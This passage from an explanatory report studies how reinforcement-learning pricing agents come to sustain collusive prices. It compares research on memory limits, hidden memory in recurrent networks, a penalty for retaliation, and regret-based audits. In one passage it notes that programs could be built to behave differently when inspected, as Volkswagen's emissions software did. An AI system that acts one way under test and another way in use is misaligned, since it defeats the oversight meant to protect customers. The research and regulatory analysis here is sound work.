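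Frick's own experiments show that random replay does not guarantee competitive prices. The agents use soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses the price. Each period, they take last period's prices as input and train on 128 records drawn at random from a buffer of up to 100,000. After 50,000 periods, the profit gain averaged about 0.30 over 100 runs and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. If both firms charged the same price, a gain of 0.30 would correspond to a price of about 1.56.

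That average is not strong evidence of coordination, since two firms setting prices at random would have a gain of about 0.40. But some of these agents learned to punish price cuts, which Han's agents with random replay never did when they faced each other. The experiments differ in the learning method, the size of the buffer and the length of training, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference.

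Frick also mentions that agents using proximal policy optimisation, a method that learns from the actions its current policy takes, reached a profit gain above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. The agents charged high prices whatever their rival did, with no punishment.

The table compares the neural-network agents, all of which could see last period's prices:

| Method | Training data | Outcome | Punishment of price cuts |
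| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Q-learning | Random recent periods | Mostly 1.47 or 1.51 | No |
| Deep Q-learning | Random periods without a higher profit than the rival | 1.79 | No |
| Soft actor-critic | Random past periods | Average profit gain of 0.30 | In some runs |
| Proximal policy optimisation | Current policy's results | Profit gain above 0.80 | No |

With two of these methods, agents charged high prices without using the past prices they could see. Neither researcher removed those prices from the state, and doing so could have changed how the agents learned. But if a finished policy charges the same high price after every history, it contains no punishment that a ban on memory could remove.

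### Which settings a firm would choose

The settings that make prices competitive are often unattractive to the firms that would have to adopt them. Asker and colleagues treat the choice between synchronous and asynchronous updating as a game between two firms. If both choose asynchronous updating, their prices average about 8.12. If either chooses synchronous updating, both end up at 2.13. (Asker and colleagues label these numbers as payoffs, but they must be prices, because two firms that share this market cannot earn more than 4 each.) Each firm earns about 3 per period when they share the market at 8.12, compared with less than 0.1 at 2.13.

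A firm therefore never loses by choosing asynchronous updating, and it gains a lot if its rival does the same. With logit demand, asynchronous updating is strictly better whatever the rival chooses. It is also easier to program, since it needs only the firm's own price and profit. Two firms could each choose it without any agreement, and cartel law usually applies only when there is one.

This doesn't mean real firms use asynchronous updating. Asker and colleagues point out that even a simple shopkeeper uses today's sales to guess what would have happened at another price, and they expect a sophisticated pricing program to do the same. How a firm tests its software could also matter. If it tests programs against a rival's recorded prices, which don't react, the program that finds the best undercut soonest will look best. Asynchronous updating shows its advantage only when both firms' programs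 learn against each other for a long time.

The choice of training data is similarly uncertain. Han considers random replay somewhat contrived and thinks firms are more likely to favour recent data or to care about how they rank against competitors. Han cites a study in which about 43 percent of firms tied incentives to performance relative to other firms. But standard deep Q-learning includes random replay, so a firm that used the standard version unchanged would have it too.

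A regulator might not have to change every firm's program. In the market with identical products, one synchronous agent was enough to bring both prices down to 2.13, because it kept undercutting any higher price its rival set. But both firms would lose nearly all their profit, so the one chosen to use the synchronous agent would have a strong reason to resist.

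## Partial limits, hidden memory and how to check for them

A regulator may not be able to stop every pricing program in a market from using past prices. It might instead restrict only one firm, hide rivals' past prices but not a firm's own, or fine programs that react to a rival's price cut. Even if the regulator banned all use of past prices, a program could still store a record of its rival's actions in another form.

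### One firm without memory

In *Memory Arms Race in Q-learning*, Siegieda and Zawisza (2026) let agents with different amounts of memory compete and concluded that the difference stabilises collusion. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda simulated the same pairings again and published how often each outcome occurred, so readers can check that conclusion.

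The market follows Maskin and Tirole's model, in which firms take turns setting prices. As in the earlier example, there are seven possible prices and production costs nothing. An agent with one period of memory sees its rival's current price, an agent with two periods also sees its own previous price, and a memoryless agent sees neither. Siegieda used α = 0.3 and δ = 0.95, and ran each pairing 1,000 times for 500,000 periods per run. The table shows outcomes over the last 50,000 periods. The mean prices are calculated from the published group averages.

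| Outcome | One period each | One period against none | One period against two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Both at 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both at 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both at 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Price cycles | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Mean price | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Unequal memory made prices steadier, since cycles became rare or disappeared, but not necessarily high. Siegieda writes that prices were higher when one agent had no memory than when both remembered one period, but in the published figures the mean price fell by almost half.

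In about three-quarters of the runs with a memoryless agent, both firms ended at a price of 1/6. This is a one-shot equilibrium price, since a firm that cut its price to 0 would earn nothing and one that raised it would sell nothing, so by that standard these runs were competitive. Siegieda instead classes the price as slightly supracompetitive because each firm earns 0.069, a little more than the 0.061 from the most competitive of Maskin and Tirole's cycles.

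In the other quarter, the agent with memory could have earned more. For example, against a memoryless rival that has settled at 1/2, it earns 0.125 per period by matching that price but could earn 0.222 by charging 1/3, without facing retaliation.

The conference abstract *Oligopolistyczna zmowa cenowa przy użyciu algorytmu Q-learning* (Siegieda, 2026) also reports that unequal memory brings more runs to a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy is a best response to the other's. However, the test in the longer paper divides the Q-value of the price an agent charges by the agent's own highest Q-value, so an agent that charges its preferred price passes automatically, even if there is a better price it has never found.

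The abstract warns of an arms race in memory, and the results give this some support. Giving one agent a second period of memory doubled the share of runs at the monopoly price, though the mean price barely rose. Taking memory away from one agent reduced both firms' average profit from 0.109 to 0.081, so neither firm would volunteer to give up its agent's memory.

These simulations suggest that prices would fall a lot if a regulator imposed the limit on one firm. But the memoryless firm in this market cannot see the price it is competing against, so Siegieda removed more than a record of the past. None of the three pairings has two memoryless agents, so they do not show whether restricting both firms would work better than restricting one.

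### Seeing only the firm's own last price

Another partial limit hides rivals' prices but lets an agent see its own price from the last period. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found that this limit can help high prices persist when an agent faces a new opponent.

The simulations used logit demand, 20 prices and eight levels of production cost from 1 to 1.7, with 250 pairs of agents at each level. Product quality rose with cost, so the equilibrium and monopoly prices differed across cost levels but the profits at those prices did not. When agents could see both firms' last prices, the average profit gain in training was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on cost. When learning was turned off and agents faced a new opponent, average profits fell to about the competitive level. If the new opponent also had a different production cost, the profit gain fell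 by 72 percent on average.

The researchers then trained agents that saw only their own last price. These agents reached high profits only at some cost levels, mainly the higher ones. But they earned almost as much against new opponents as they had in training, whether those profits were high or low. Letting them keep learning after the switch lowered their profits.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the table. An agent that sees both prices has 400 rows and can learn complex responses that suit one partner's habits but fail with another's, while an agent that sees only its own price has 20 rows and has to rely on simpler patterns.

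More basically, an agent that sees only its own last price cannot react to its rival once learning is off. If its table maps 1.5 to 1.7, 1.7 to 1.9, and 1.9 to 1.9, it will climb from 1.5 to 1.9 and stay there against any rival, including one that undercuts it every period. Its prices carry over to a new rival because they did not depend on the old rival's prices.

A threat of retaliation therefore cannot be keeping these prices high. The agent could use its own last price to track the stages of a price war, but it cannot tell when to start one. If production cost is 1 and such an agent charges the monopoly price of 1.925, a rival could charge 1.66 and earn 22 percent more in every period than by matching that price. If two of these agents keep charging high prices, it is because neither has learned that undercutting is more profitable, as with agents that have no memory.

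A rule that bans only the use of competitors' prices, rather than all memory, could make prices higher in some markets than no rule at all. Learning took more than a million periods in these simulations, so Eschenbaum and colleagues expect firms to train their programs offline before using them. Programs trained to react to one competitor's prices tend to price competitively against a new one, while programs that see only their own prices stay at the price level they learned, which would depend on the market. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their programs.

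### A fine for reacting to a price cut

A designer can also leave past prices in the state and penalise the agent for using them to retaliate. Sivachandran and Paleja propose a method of this kind, called CURB, in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*.

The fine depends on how differently an agent prices after its rival has defected and after it has not. In the pricing experiments, a rival counts as having defected if its last price was below the median of recent prices. CURB compares the agent's responses in the two cases by their total variation distance:

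TV = ½ × Σ |P(a after a defection) − P(a otherwise)|

The sum runs over every price a the agent can charge, and P is the probability that it charges that price. If the agent always charges 1.81, whether or not there was a defection, the distance is 0. If it always charges 1.54 after a defection and 1.81 otherwise, the distance is 1. If it charges 1.54 after 30 percent of defections and 1.81 the rest of the time, the distance is 0.3. The distance doesn't depend on the size of the price cut, so an agent that answers every defection with a cut of one price step gets the same fine as one that starts a full price war.

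The agent then learns from its profit minus λ × TV, where λ sets the size of the fine. In the logit duopoly, agents without CURB charged about 1.82 and had a profit gain of 0.88. With CURB and λ = 0.5, they charged about 1.47 and had a profit gain of about 0.002. A λ of 0.2 worked nearly as well, while 0.05 had little effect.

Besides the fine, CURB feeds each agent invented experiences in which the agent undercuts its rival, meets no retaliation and earns the profit that the demand formula predicts. When Sivachandran and Paleja tested the two parts separately, the fine removed only part of the profit gain and the invented experiences hardly changed it. The profit gain came close to zero only when they used both.

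They explain that the fine may not be enough, because an agent can avoid it by always charging the monopoly price, whatever its rival does. Normally the rival would learn to undercut, and the agent would learn to lower its price too. But if both settle on always charging the monopoly price, neither reacts to the other, so neither pays the fine. The invented experiences are meant to show such agents that undercutting is profitable.

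Using the fine alone is close to the experiment that was missing earlier, because it discourages agents from reacting to past prices without shrinking their tables. The partial fall in profits suggests that retaliation explains some of the high prices and missed opportunities explain the rest. The fine doesn't fully separate the two causes, because it may not have eliminated every reaction and it also changed the rewards the agents learned from.

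Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if the fine λ is large enough, two agents cannot settle on an equilibrium that depends on punishment. Ruling out milder punishments takes a larger fine. Even for grim trigger in the logit market at δ = 0.95, their formula requires a λ of roughly 0.8 or more. The experiments used smaller fines than the theorem covers, so the evidence for those fines is only experimental.

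An agent can also incur the fine without punishing anyone. When a rival lowers its price because its costs have fallen, an agent's most profitable reply is usually to lower its own price somewhat, and CURB would count that as retaliation. Memoryless agents that are still learning could be fined too, if the program estimates the distance using the prices they actually charged. In the four-period price war shown earlier, agent 2 charged the low price after two of agent 1's three low prices and never after a high one. The estimated distance would be two-thirds, even though neither agent's state included past prices.

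A regulator that required CURB would also have to change the learning rule in each firm's program and supply a demand formula for the invented experiences. Even without a fine, synchronous updating could use that formula to teach memoryless agents that undercutting is profitable.

### Other places to keep the past

Much of the other information a pricing program uses reflects past prices, most directly the firm's own sales. In the logit market, a firm that charges 1.925 sells 0.365 units if its rival charges the same, but only 0.216 if the rival cuts to 1.66. If the program's state contains its own last price and sales, it can tell the two cases apart, and with the demand formula it could work out the rival's exact price.

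Real demand fluctuates, so a fall in sales is a less reliable sign of a price cut, but it can still be enough to support collusion. In the quantity-setting market that Sivachandran and Paleja also used, agents that saw a noisy version of their rivals' output still colluded, though less than agents that saw it exactly. The program needs sales figures to learn, so the most a regulator could do is stop it from including the latest ones in its state.

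Stock levels are harder to exclude. Friedrich and colleagues found that neural-network agents can learn to collude in markets with fixed supply and a sell-by date, such as those for airline tickets and hotel rooms. Suppose an airline has 1,000 seats to sell, charges 1.925, and faces 1,000 potential customers a day with the demand used above. After one day it has 635 seats left if its rival also charged 1.925, and 784 if the rival cut its price to 1.66. A program that sees the number of unsold seats could respond to the higher number with a price war.

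The extra 149 unsold seats also stay in the count on later days, so the stock level can preserve evidence of a price cut for longer than one period of price memory would. But an airline with too many empty seats has good reason to lower its price even without a rival. A regulator who saw the program react to its stock could not tell from that alone whether it was punishing a rival.

A recurrent neural network can keep a record that is not among its inputs, because it passes some numbers from each period to the next. In an invented example, a program plays the earlier two-price game with its latest profit as its only input. It keeps one number, h, which starts at 0. Each period it halves h, then adds 1 if it has just earned nothing. It charges the low price if h is at least 0.4.

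When a rival undercuts this program, h rises to 1 and then falls to 0.5 and 0.25. The program therefore charges the low price for two periods before returning to the high one. As shown earlier, two periods of low prices are enough to deter undercutting if δ is above about 0.62. An inspector who looked only for prices among the inputs would find none. Resetting h every period would remove this memory.

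Learning that continues after deployment has a similar effect, even if the program stores nothing else. Suppose a firm freezes a memoryless program during the day and retrains it every night on that day's profits. If the rival cuts its price on Monday, the retraining lowers the Q-value of the high price, and the program may charge less on Tuesday. A regulator who tested the program on Monday afternoon would have seen no reaction to the cut.

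Continued learning can also rebuild high prices. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let agents that could see both firms' prices continue learning against new opponents, without exploration, their profit gains recovered after a long time to between 0.65 and 0.88, depending on the two firms' costs. A regulator could forbid further learning, but the program could not then adjust to new costs or demand.

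### Checking what the program can react to

One way to enforce a limit on memory is to inspect the program. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a 2018 proposal by Joseph Harrington to prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties and to look for those properties inside the program. The ability to react to rivals' past prices could be one such property.

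Courts have been reluctant to impose anything similar on human managers. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues cite, Judge Breyer asked how one could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". A rule on inputs comes close to such an order for software, because if none of the programs in a market can react to past prices, a firm has no such reactions to take into account.

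Harrington considered having a regulator inspect a program by reading its source code or running it on simulated inputs. Hartline and colleagues object that reading code requires expensive experts, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Simulated tests can cover only a few of the situations the program will face, and a firm could design it to behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. Hidden memory adds to these problems, because the regulator would have to know that sales, stock or a stored number can stand in for a rival's price.

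Memoryless agents stuck at a high price would pass both inspections, since they have no past prices to react to, but customers would still pay the high price.

### Checking whether a better price was available

Hartline and colleagues propose to test outcomes instead. Their principle is that a seller is not colluding if it is charging approximately the most profitable price given what its competitors charge. To measure how far a seller is from this, they use calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, an auditor takes all the periods in which it charged that price and finds the replacement that would have earned the most in those periods, with rivals' prices unchanged. The regret is the average gain per period from making all these replacements:

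regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [profit at σ(pₜ) − profit at pₜ]

Here pₜ is the price in period t, T is the number of periods, and σ assigns a replacement to each price. As a competent seller learns, its regret should shrink towards zero.

The auditor has to consider a separate replacement for each price because a seller may know something about its customers. In an example from the paper, a seller recognises buyers who would not pay much and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn it more than this combination, so a test that compared its profit with the profit from the best single price would not detect a problem. But the seller would earn more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret detects this.

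Memoryless agents at a high price fail this test. If both charge the monopoly price in the logit market, each could earn 0.075 more per period by undercutting to 1.66, and that forgone profit is its regret. If both charge 1.77, close to the average in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, the best reply is about 1.60 and the regret is about 0.030, or 9 percent of profit. This regret does not shrink while the agents stay at that price.

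A pair that plays grim trigger also fails the audit, because the auditor holds the rival's prices fixed and ignores any retaliation. The regulator therefore does not have to decide whether the agents punish each other or have missed a profitable undercut. The table shows how each check would treat four kinds of agent that charge a high price, with learning off. The regret audit results assume that the regulator has enough data and a good estimate of costs.

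| Agent | Ban on rivals' past prices | Forced price cut | CURB's fine | Regret audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grim trigger | Caught | Caught | Fined | Fails |
| Recurrent network that sees only its own profit | Missed | Caught | Fined | Fails |
| Sees only its own last price | Missed | Missed | Not fined | Fails |
| No memory | Missed | Missed | Not fined | Fails |

Those two assumptions matter a great deal. A regulator usually does not know a seller's costs, so in Hartline and colleagues' test it chooses a range of plausible costs and uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. If a unit cost 1.34 instead of 1, a price of 1.77 would be the best reply to a rival charging 1.77. At a unit cost of 1.53, a price of 1.925 would be the best reply to a rival charging 1.925. If the regulator allows costs of up to 1.2, the regret at 1.77 falls from 0.030 to about 0.005. Agents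 could then charge well above the competitive price and still pass. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers can act as though their costs were higher, because regulators already face this problem with human sellers.

The data requirement is more demanding, because an auditor normally does not know what a seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. The seller's program must therefore record the probability with which it chose each price, and charge every price on its list at least occasionally. If it charges a price in 1 percent of periods, the auditor counts each sale at that price 100 times to make up for the missing periods. The test adds a safety margin for the resulting error, and a program that has stopped exploring fails because the margin becomes too large. An agent stuck at a high price would therefore fail even if the auditor never found the profitable undercut.

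However, an honest seller might need a very long time to pass the test. Suppose it has 15 prices up to 1.97, charges each at least 1 percent of the time, and has to show with 95 percent confidence that its regret is below 0.03, the level at which agents charging 1.77 would fail. By the published formula, the safety margin alone stays above 0.03 for about 180 billion periods, or 20 million years of hourly prices. The formula allows for the worst case, so a better test might need much less data. Hartline, Wang and Zhang published a refinement in 2025 based on "pessimistic calibrated regret".

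The problem largely disappears if the regulator knows how demand depends on prices, because the regulator can then calculate the regret from the prices both firms charged, and the seller does not have to explore. In auctions, an auditor could do the same with the lowest winning bid if the platform discloses it.

A strict ban on hidden memory could conflict with this kind of audit. The algorithms that Hartline and colleagues cite as having vanishing calibrated regret choose each price using the full history of their own past prices and sales, so a regulator that banned keeping this history would ban the programs most likely to pass the audit.
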